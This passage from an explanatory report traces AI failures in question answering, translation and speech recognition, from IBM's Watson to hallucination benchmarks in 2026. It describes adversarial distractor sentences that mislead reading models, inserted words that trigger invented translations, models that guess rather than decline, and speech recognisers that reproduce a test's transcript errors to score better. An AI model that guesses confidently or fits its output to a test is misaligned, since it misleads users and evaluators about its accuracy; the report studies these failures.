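4. Evidence scoring: it searches again for each remaining candidate and finds passages such as "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally. Another compares the grammar of the clue and the passage, and favours Nixon because he received the pardon. Watson had more than 50 such scoring programs.
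5. Confidence: a model trained on old clues combines the scores into an estimate of how likely each candidate is to be right. Watson presses the buzzer if the best estimate is high enough.

Watson's later steps could not make up for a failed search, and the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for only about 85% of clues. Lists of possible answers were little help because the clues were so varied. In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different answer types, such as "country" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common types covered fewer than half of them. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

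By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of clues and get about 85% of those right. Out of 100 clues, that is about 60 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 30 clues left unanswered.

In January 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the greatest *Jeopardy!* champions, by $77,147 to $24,000 and $21,600. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, describes the match as the culmination of almost four years of work.

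Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto. It had learned to give category names little weight, since many of them are puns, and the clue didn't mention the United States. Its confidence was about 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. Normally it wouldn't have buzzed in with confidence that low, but every contestant has to answer the final clue.

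### Moving Watson to other subjects

IBM intended Watson's design to be general, but many of its parts suited only *Jeopardy!*. When the team tested the system on TREC questions in 2008, it got about 35% right, compared with more than 50% on *Jeopardy!* clues. The team then added components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra and retrained the final ranking on TREC questions, which raised accuracy above 60%. In 2010 a better version scored 51% before adaptation and 67% after. Watson had become less brittle, but it still needed repairs for a new setting, which the definition of a cure rules out.

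To adapt Watson to medicine, IBM's engineers had to add medical textbooks and journals, collect medical questions with known answers for retraining, and write components that recognised diseases, symptoms and treatments. Unlike a quiz clue, a patient's record can run to many pages, most of them irrelevant to the decision at hand, and doctors may disagree about the right answer. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson-based adviser for cancer doctors, then shelved it without putting it into clinical use. Auditors criticised the centre's management of the project, so the technology may not have been the only problem.

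### Neural readers

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) describes DrQA, a much simpler system with two parts. The retriever looks for Wikipedia articles that share words and pairs of words with the question, and gives rare words more weight. The reader, a recurrent neural network, then looks for the answer in the top five articles. As *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains, it predicts where an answer starts and ends in each article and gives that answer a confidence score. In essence, the score is

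P(answer starts at word i) × P(answer ends at word j)

If the network gives "Nixon" a probability of 0.7 as the first word and 0.8 as the last, the one-word answer "Nixon" scores 0.56.

DrQA's reader learned mainly from SQuAD, a collection of about 100,000 questions that crowd workers had written about Wikipedia paragraphs, so nobody had to list answer types for it. Given the right paragraph, the reader produced exactly the expected answer about 70% of the time. When DrQA had to search all of Wikipedia, this fell to about 30%, because the retriever missed some articles and the reader had many more wrong phrases to choose from.

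These reading systems also relied on shortcuts. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to SQuAD paragraphs a sentence that resembled the question but didn't change the right answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. When Jia and Liang added that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a leading model answered "Jeff Dean".

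The added sentences reduced the average F1 score of 16 models, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell only from about 93% to 80%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that human readers can understand the added sentences. Adding ungrammatical strings of words reduced the average of four models to 7%. The results show that the models often picked a phrase near familiar words, whether or not it answered the question. Jia and Liang designed the additions to mislead, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary text would cause such mistakes.

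### Searching by meaning

DrQA's retriever could miss a passage that used different words from the question. Vladimir Karpukhin and colleagues (2020) give the example "Who is the bad guy in Lord of the Rings?", which can be answered from a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". Their method, dense retrieval, trains two networks to match questions with the passages that answer them, much as CLIP matches pictures with captions. On questions that people had typed into Google, dense retrieval's top 20 passages contained the answer 78% of the time, compared with 59% for word matching.

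But dense retrieval was also brittle. Nandan Thakur and colleagues (2021) found that several dense retrievers did worse on average than word matching when tested on unfamiliar collections.

Also in 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model reads the retrieved passages and writes an answer in its own words. Developers can update such a system by replacing its documents. The team kept the network the same and asked the system about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. It named about 70% of the holders correctly with Wikipedia from the matching year, and 12% or less with Wikipedia from the wrong year.

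### Answering from memory

A language model can also answer questions without any documents, using what it learned in training. Adam Roberts, Colin Raffel and Noam Shazeer (2020) trained T5, a transformer with 11 billion weights, on questions and answers alone. It got up to about 60% right on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.

GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released the same year, answered 64% of TriviaQA's questions correctly from memory without being trained on them, and 71% when its instructions included some examples. It did much worse on the questions people had typed into Google, answering 15% correctly without examples and 30% with them.

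### The failures that disappeared

PIQUANT had lost more than half its accuracy when the form of the questions changed. GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, but on TriviaQA it beat a T5 model trained on questions and answers. This is good evidence that a system no longer needs parts designed for each type of question. Watson had needed separate components for rhymes and other puzzles, and IBM had persuaded the show to exclude clues that required spoken instructions from the host. Users can now include such instructions in the text they give a language model.

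The change is clearest when a system takes on a new subject. Watson needed new documents, new components and retraining to attempt medical questions. Harsha Nori and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model, practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and it beat the passing score by more than 20 points without special training in medicine or elaborate instructions. However, exam questions are far tidier than patients' records, and some may have appeared in GPT-4's training text.

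Evidence on rewording is less direct. A model that depended on having seen a question's exact words should do worse on unpublished questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has both public and private questions. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Both sets come from the same test, however, so the result is stronger evidence that models can handle unfamiliar questions than that they can handle unfamiliar kinds of question.

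### Why training produces guesses

Language models still often answer questions when they lack the information to do so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if everything in the text is true. They relate writing true statements to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). On an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, the following holds:

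share of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × (share it sorts wrongly) − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, is small if the model's probabilities fit its training text well. For birthdays the middle term is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model would misclassify 10% of birthday claims, nearly 20% or more of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

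A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For such facts, the error rate after this first stage should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. Suppose 20 out of 100 statements about birthdays concern people the text mentions nowhere else. If the text had been longer, about 20% of the additional statements would probably have concerned people it hadn't already mentioned. A model that imitates the text well will write about such people roughly that often, and it has to make up their birthdays.

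Models can still avoid guessing. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it imitates the text poorly, and later training can teach a model to decline. The theory's definition of a fact can be odd. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counted as true only what the source documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia left out. The 2025 paper instead begins by dividing statements into valid ones and errors.

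### Why grading rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives later training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Take an invented model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and would guess right on one in ten of the others:

| Scoring rule | Declines the other 40 | Guesses all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 64 |
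| Right answers minus wrong answers | 60 | 28 |

Guessing works well when wrong answers carry no penalty, but badly when they do. *Jeopardy!* deducts money for wrong answers, so IBM designed Watson around confidence estimates.

OpenAI tested two of its models on SimpleQA, its collection of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranking them by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

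Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state how confident a model must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then gains, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model with 60% confidence should decline to answer.

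Some rankings have begun to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in the company's main index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong answers.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its hallucination rate is

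wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not get right, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are false. The rate also cannot distinguish guesses from false beliefs the model picked up in training.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports how often models gave a wrong answer when they did not know the right one. In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% in November for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model knew more than any other except Claude Fable 5.2.

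The published figures allow a rough estimate of the results for 100 questions. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

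Claude Fable 5.1 gave 20 more right answers than Gemini 4 Argon, but also 20 more wrong ones, so their net scores are equal. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone preparing for a pub quiz would probably prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while a pharmacist might prefer Gemini 4 Argon. By the same formula, Watson's rate in 2010 was about 26%, although quiz clues are too different from these questions for a fair comparison.

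Models have improved quickly on this test. Only four of the first 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate on the original version of the test. Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, so results from the two versions are not comparable. The model Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old version and 4% on the new one.

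### Models that search the web

Many language models can now search the web before they answer, so they need to remember much less. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38% of SimpleQA questions right from memory, while a version with search got 90%. SimpleQA is close to the best case for search, because its question writers had to support each answer with a web page.

Questions about current events are harder. The European Broadcasting Union evaluated AI assistants' answers about the news and found significant problems in 45% of them, according to a summary by Voronoi. The most common problem was missing or misleading sources, in 31% of answers, while about 20% had major problems with accuracy. The union tested free versions of four assistants in mid-2025, so current ones may do better.

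Search can return an outdated page or nothing useful, and the model must then either answer or decline. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models with search, since ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search doesn't settle the question. The assistants in the news study declined to answer only about 0.5% of the questions.

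## 2018 to 2026: fluent invention replaces visible error

Question-answering models guess when they lack information. Neural speech recognisers and translation systems sometimes write fluent text unrelated to the recording or source sentence, even though it contains what they need. Older systems made more mistakes, but many were easy to spot, such as the German words that phrase-based systems left untranslated in English sentences.

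### How a decoder comes to invent text

A neural decoder writes one word at a time, and each word's probability depends on both the input and the words written so far. In a clear recording, the sound mostly determines the next word. But silence or noise hardly favours one word over another, so the earlier words and patterns learned from the training text largely determine what the decoder writes next.

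In one recording, a speaker said "Cinderella danced with the prince and" and trailed off. Whisper transcribed these words correctly and then added "Thank you for watching!" Some invented probabilities show how this can happen. Suppose that after "and" the decoder gives 30% to the marker that ends the transcript and 40% to "Thank". Once it has written "Thank", it gives 95% to "you", then 90% to "for", 95% to "watching" and 98% to the end marker. The whole addition has a probability of

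0.40 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.32

which is higher than the 30% for stopping. Only the first word was a guess. The (geometric) average over the five steps is about 80%, so a confidence score calculated that way would look reassuring.

The older recognisers also had a language model, but their acoustic model had to match every frame of sound to a phone in the proposed words. Silence resembles none of the dozen or so phones in "Thank you for watching". Phrase-based translation programs could only use table entries that matched the source words. A neural decoder doesn't have to tie each word it writes to a particular part of the input.

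### What triggers invented translations

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, named these translations hallucinations. They took sentences that a network translated well, inserted one extra word, and checked whether the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one. *Hallucination*, a blog post that summarises the work, reports that they could trigger this in 73% of sentences when the network used the simplest method of searching for a translation, and in 48% when it used a wider search. A small transformer was less susceptible, at 15%. The researchers deliberately looked for words that cause hallucinations, so ordinary typing errors would cause them much less often.

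*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) links the effect to memorisation. The researchers trained many transformers on different random parts of a German-English collection and calculated, for each sentence,

memorisation = average translation quality with the sentence in training − average quality without it

A high value means the network translates the sentence well only if it has trained on that sentence. The researchers then inserted common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and of 100 random ones. At least one insertion produced an invented translation for 51 of the memorised sentences, but only one of the random ones. The difference shrank with a cruder measure of memorisation that counted only exact matches, where the counts were eight and four.

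Mismatched training examples can cause invention even when nobody alters the input. The same researchers added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to 160,000 good ones, in several patterns, and tested the resulting networks on 21 German sentences. In one pattern, each of 21 English sentences was paired with a thousand different, unrelated German sentences. The network trained on this mixture invented translations for 43% of the test sentences, while the network trained without wrong pairs invented none. Most of the inventions were exact copies of English sentences from the training data. The network translated a sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future as a statement that a football player had never experienced such a victory. In the reverse pattern, where each of the 21 German sentences was paired with a thousand different English ones, 76% of the translations were repetitive loops.

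In all these cases, BLEU scores on the ordinary test stayed within half a point of the clean network's, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

The first pattern may also explain why Whisper invents the phrase "Thank you for watching!" The subtitles of many online videos end with those words, presumably sometimes over music or silence. Whisper would then have learned to associate the phrase with many unrelated stretches of audio.

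### How often translation systems invent

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, measured how often this happens with unaltered text. They tested the M2M models, which are transformers trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web, and SMaLL100, a small model that learned from the largest M2M model. The test sentences came from Wikipedia and covered 64 translation directions into and out of English. They used automatic detectors to find translations that drew very little on the source or contained repeated text. The table gives the percentage of translations with invented text.

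| Model | Little training data: average | Little training data: median | Moderate data: average | Plentiful data: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 0.4 billion weights | 15.2 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| M2M, 1.2 billion weights | 12.5 | 1.4 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| M2M, 12 billion weights | 11.2 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.000 |
| SMaLL100, 0.3 billion weights | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

The averages for languages with little data are far above the medians because a few translation directions were extremely bad. In a separate test without English, the middle-sized model invented text for nearly half the sentences in directions such as Afrikaans to Zulu. More than one in eight of the inventions in Tamil contained toxic language, and the researchers found exact matches for such translations in the web text used to build the training data.

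Two of the earlier triggers had become much weaker. In the languages with the most data, misspelling a word or inserting a common one did not cause the M2M models to invent anything. Medical text led to no more invention than Wikipedia text, whereas Müller and colleagues had found that invention was a major reason for failure on unfamiliar kinds of text. Their networks had trained on one kind of text, while M2M's web data covered many. The reduction in brittleness mainly benefits people who use well-documented languages.

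ChatGPT failed in other ways. When Guerreiro and colleagues altered the source sentences, it sometimes wrote in the wrong language or replied that it could not translate an English sentence into Vietnamese. A user would notice most of those failures immediately.

Much higher failure rates for language models come from a test that used only sentences already known to cause failures. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Tianjin University and the Chinese company Alibaba, had four commercial models translate about four million English sentences, producing some 16 million translations. Three other language models searched these for failures, and professional linguists confirmed 5,435, or about one in 3,000 translations. The researchers then gave the sentences behind those failures to 17 models. Most of the models failed on 33% to 58% of them,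 and one failed on 84%. These results do not support the claim in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* (Voss, 2026) that language models hallucinate in 33% to nearly 60% of translations.

The percentages therefore describe sentences on which at least one model had already failed. One in 3,000 is closer to an everyday rate for the 11 widely used languages in the study, though the automatic search may have missed some cases. The count also includes untranslated text and text in the wrong language, and wrong-language text alone made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's failures. Other failures were much harder to notice. One English sentence mentioned getting a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a shopping site.

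### Whisper's invented sentences

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. A program picked out recordings where Whisper's two transcripts differed and it had produced more words than the speaker had said. The researchers then checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4% of the total. This is probably an undercount, because the method missed any invention that was the same both times.

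The 187 recordings gave 312 transcripts with inventions over the two runs. The researchers classified 38% of these as harmful, in three overlapping groups:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. After a sentence about rescuing a father and a cat, Whisper added one about a "blood-soaked stroller".
- 13% contained invented names, relationships or medical conditions.
- 8% imitated a broadcaster or official source, for example by thanking viewers or giving a web address.

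Invention was more common in recordings of speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than in those of other speakers (1.2%), probably because of pauses. Non-speech took up 41% of the recording time for people with aphasia and 15% for the rest. But the link is fairly weak. In the researchers' fitted model, going from 15% to 41% non-speech multiplies the odds of an invention by about 1.3. Among speakers with aphasia, recordings with inventions averaged 42.4% non-speech, compared with 40.6% for those without.

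The word error rate barely reflects this problem. The recordings averaged about 14 spoken words. If 14 out of 1,000 such recordings each gain an invented ten-word sentence, that makes 140 insertions in 14,000 spoken words. The rate rises by one percentage point, as it would if the word "the" were inserted 140 times.

In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings, down from an average of 156 in each earlier run. Chance cannot explain the fall. A random sample of 250 recordings turned up one new case.

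Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies produced no invented text when transcribing the same 187 recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison was biased against Whisper because they had selected the recordings on which it failed. Other systems might have failed on other recordings.

### Silence, music and noise

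Invented text is far more common when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper's large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of such clips in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). Typical outputs were subtitle phrases, repeated acknowledgements and imitations of animal sounds. The rate depends heavily on the sounds chosen. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 87% for the same version on another collection.

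Ordinary speech recognition tests do not include clips without speech. The word error rate divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined when nobody speaks. A developer who optimises only for that measure has little reason to train a system to output no text for these clips.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Transcription to Reformulation*, tested seven newer systems on 520 clips of background noise, silence, music and speech too faint for people to understand. The systems wrote text for 5.4% to 16.0% of the clips, so the problem no longer belongs to one company, if it ever did. The results for some of the systems were:

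| System | Clips with invented text | Average length of an invention |
|---|---|---|
| StepAudio-R1 | 5.4% | 9 characters |
| FunASR-Nano | 6.9% | 54 characters |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 13 characters |
| UniGSR | 15.0% | 17 characters |
| FireRed | 16.0% | 14 characters |

FunASR-Nano invented text for fewer than half as many clips as UniGSR, the researchers' own system, but invented more text in total. The paper gives two different accounts of how faint speech was scored, so the results for silence, noise and music are easier to interpret than the totals.

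### Detection and remedies

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) detect invented translations by measuring how much the source sentence contributed to the translation, using only the translation network's own calculations. They also point out that the probability a network gives its whole translation had proved more informative than earlier purpose-built detectors. According to *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), the pattern in which a network draws on the source words is a better sign of invention than the overall balance between the source and the words already written.

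A program that detects an invented translation can replace it with one from another system. Guerreiro and colleagues found that this worked poorly within the M2M family, whose models were trained on the same data and often failed on the same sentences. Systems trained on different data, especially Meta's No Language Left Behind, gave much better replacements.

Changing the model can prevent some inventions. Agarwal and colleagues added altered copies of the training sentences, which significantly reduced invention, but the protection was best against the kinds of insertion used in training, so it counts as hand repair rather than a cure. SMaLL100's low rates of invention suggest a more general remedy. Its decoder has three layers where the M2M models have 12, and its training data had equal amounts of text for every translation direction. Guerreiro and colleagues think the smaller decoder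 has to rely more on the encoder's representation of the source. But SMaLL100 still copied some of its teacher model's toxic inventions. Speech recognisers can pass on defects in the same way. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers have trained several newer ones on Whisper's transcripts.

For speech, the simplest remedy is to delete phrases that Whisper often invents, using a list like the one in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, but this could also delete a real "thank you". *Calm-Whisper* (2025) modifies some of the network's attention units and reports over 80% fewer inventions on non-speech audio, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues shifted the encoder's output away from patterns associated with invention, without changing the weights. This cut the rate of invention from 87% to 27% for large-v3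 and from 73% to 14% for a small version, but made transcripts of real speech slightly less accurate.

A system can also learn to abstain, which in transcription means writing nothing. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) describes a recogniser for whispered speech that learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is. It wrote text for 4.5% of noise recordings, compared with 25% to 36% for four other systems. A system that never wrote anything would score 0%, so this figure is useful only alongside accuracy on real speech.

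### Whether hidden errors are worse

A system can make fewer mistakes and still leave more of them in the finished text. Suppose an old and a new system each translate 1,000 sentences, and a reader corrects every error they notice:

| Invented example | Wrong sentences | Share noticed | Corrected | Left in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| New system | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 |

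Total errors fall by 60%, while unnoticed errors double. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to notice and correct it. If missing one is k times as bad, the old system's errors add up to 90 + 10k and the new system's to 20 + 20k, so the new system is better when k is below 7. That is probably true of film subtitles, where a wrong line does little harm, but not of a prescription.

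Readers may well notice a larger share of inventions than in this example, but the share is uncertain. *Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions in speech transcripts. Many of Whisper's inventions are absurd, such as an invitation to visit SnowBibbleDog.com after a speaker had introduced a picture book about Cinderella. Older systems also made hidden errors, because a recogniser that confused "Tuesday" with "Thursday" still produced a sensible sentence. Translation is riskier, since people who need a translation usually cannot check it against the original.

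Translation between widely used languages probably passes the third test of a cure, because invented text is so rare that it is unlikely to outweigh the errors that disappeared. Invented text is too common to say the same for languages with little training data. Speech recognition passes for clear recordings of continuous speech, but long pauses and unattended microphones still cause problems unless the developer has added one of the remedies.

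Even rare errors matter in medical notes. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, a watchdog for the country's health service, warned that AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write them up, were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud 2026) summarises the warning from a report in The Guardian. Some of these errors may be mishearings, but a misheard drug name looks as plausible on the page as an invented one. Patients often found the mistakes, which suggests that doctors had overlooked them. The medicines regulator has decided not to class the scribes as medical devices, so according to Healthwatch nobody will check their safety and effectiveness across England.

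## 2020 to 2026: failures that remain in speech, translation and object recognition

Besides inventing text, current systems still make ordinary transcription errors, and they make far more of them for some speakers than for others. The best systems transcribe an Indonesian reading aloud almost perfectly, but get about half the words wrong when Moroccans talk casually in their own dialect.

### Speech: race and accent

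In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was equally large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain it.

In a newer comparison, *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recruited 156 people with 14 accents to improvise calls between customers and call-centre staff. The 12 open systems they tested are unlikely to have trained on these recordings, because none was public beforehand. The table gives word error rates in per cent for some of the accents.

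| Accent | Average of 12 systems | Best system (Qwen3-ASR 1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| General American | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Southern American | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| African American Vernacular | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| British | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Scottish | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Chinese | 14.6 | 10.3 |
| Singaporean | 14.8 | 10.9 |

In the newer study, the error rate of speech recognition was 3 percentage points higher for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of General American, compared with a racial gap of 16 points in 2020. The relative gap shrank less, from 84% more errors to 42% more. These figures are only a rough guide to progress, because the two studies recorded different people in different situations. The newer study had ten speakers of African American Vernacular English, nine of them women.

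Other differences between accents are also uncertain because each accent had so few speakers. Some of the variation probably comes from individual voices, microphones or topics. Canadian English, for example, sounds much like General American, yet its average error rate was 9.9%. But all 12 systems made more than twice as many errors on their worst accent as on their best, so choosing a more accurate system does not eliminate the gap.

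### Speech: cuts, echoes and pauses

Most of these systems need long recordings cut into pieces, and Beck and colleagues found that how the recordings are cut can affect accuracy more than the speaker's accent does. Whisper's large-v3 version got 10.7% of words wrong when people had marked where each utterance began and ended, but 42.9% when a program cut the same recordings every 30 seconds. Each recording contained only one side of a call, so many of the 30-second pieces presumably included long silences. Not all systems have this weakness. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had an error rate of about 8% with either method.

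Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, present WildASR, a test that changes one condition at a time. They ran seven widely used systems on English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On clean recordings of people reading sentences aloud, the average error rate was 5.7%. They then altered these recordings, along with others of spontaneous conversation. The English error rates, in per cent, were:

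| Alteration | Read speech | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 19.9 |
| Mobile phone line | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Landline | 10.4 | 20.5 |
| Echo | 9.5 | 31.9 |
| Distant microphone | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| Overloaded microphone | 15.6 | 30.6 |
| Noise inserted between stretches of speech | 6.7 | 87.6 |

Unaltered conversation produced almost five times as many errors as unaltered read speech. Telephone lines made little difference to the error rate on conversation. In 2013, removing the frequencies that a telephone line loses had nearly doubled the error rate of Yu and colleagues' network. Much of that failure has therefore gone, although the landline format still more than doubled errors on read speech.

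The inserted noises lasted less than half a second each and no more than two seconds in total. In Japanese and Korean conversation, they raised the error rate to about 140%, which is possible only if the systems output a lot of text that nobody had spoken. These rates are averages over seven systems, and one system that repeats a phrase endlessly can raise them considerably.

Tay and colleagues also include recordings of children, older people and people with regional or foreign accents, and say that current systems often fail on these groups. Children's speech is hard to transcribe because their voices are higher, their rhythm is irregular and they often restart sentences.

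### Speech: languages and dialects

The gap between reading and conversation is also wide in other languages. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 690 hours of YouTube speech for *GigaSpeechBench*, favoring spontaneous conversation, and had people transcribe it. The table compares the lowest error rate any system achieved on these recordings with the lowest on FLEURS, the collection of read sentences that WildASR also uses. Error rates are percentages of words, or of characters for Japanese and Korean.

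| Language | Read sentences | YouTube speech |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| Korean | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| Thai | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| Indonesian | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Malay | 3.9 | 25.2 |
| Japanese | 2.4 | 25.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 7.8 | 37.1 |

The lowest error rate for Moroccan Arabic was 51.3%. Among Chinese dialects it ranged from 6.1% for Cantonese to 43.2% for Gan, and for Scottish English it was 23.7%. Some of these recordings would be hard for people too, because voices overlap or the background is noisy. The lack of a standard spelling in some dialects probably also inflates the error rate, since a system can recognize a word correctly but spell it differently from the transcriber.

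### Speech: systems that reproduce a test's mistakes

Very low error rates on public tests can also be misleading. In VoxPopuli, a widely used collection of European Parliament speeches, the official transcript may have only "Mr President" where the speaker said "Thank you, Mr President". In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) found transcript errors in about 40% of the English test clips, affecting roughly 3% of the words. A system that transcribed every word correctly would therefore have an error rate of about 3%, and one that reproduced the mistakes could score better.

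Lebryk and colleagues, who work at the voice company Hume AI, tested 11 open systems in three ways:

- They checked whether a system wrote what the speaker had said or the mistake in the official transcript.
- They silenced a number in the recording, such as the "50" in a phrase about 50 experts, and checked whether the system wrote it anyway.
- They checked whether a system switched between "Mr" and "Mister" to suit the test, since VoxPopuli uses the abbreviation and LibriSpeech spells the word out.

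The highest-scoring systems often reproduced the official transcript even when the audio contradicted it or was missing. They had apparently learned to recognise the test's recordings by their sound and to follow the patterns in its transcripts. When the researchers gave them only a short piece of audio around a disputed word, the systems could transcribe the word correctly.

This behavior mostly disappeared on recordings unlike those in the test, and it weakened on new speakers from the same parliament. It therefore does little harm to ordinary users, but it makes the systems look more accurate than they are. It can also persist when researchers add noise or echo to public recordings, so it may affect part of WildASR. AppTek's newly recorded calls avoid the problem.

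Speech recognition now works on data from new sources, without retraining, for adults who speak clearly with a General American or Australian accent. It also works for read speech in many widely spoken languages, but not yet for casual speech in Moroccan Arabic or Gan. It is harder to judge whether recognizers' drop in accuracy on difficult recordings is now close to people's, without people's scores on the same recordings. In 2017, IBM's best human transcriber made a third more errors on calls between friends and relatives than on calls between strangers, so a fivefold increase in recognizers' errors from reading to conversation looks excessive. The 140% error rates are also strong evidence that, in conversation with noisy pauses, recognizers have replaced their older mistakes with invented text that is at least as bad.

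### Translation: machines against hired translators

Translation between major languages has improved so much that older tests are now too easy. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, says the best systems have mostly "solved" a standard test of translation from English into 55 languages and dialects.

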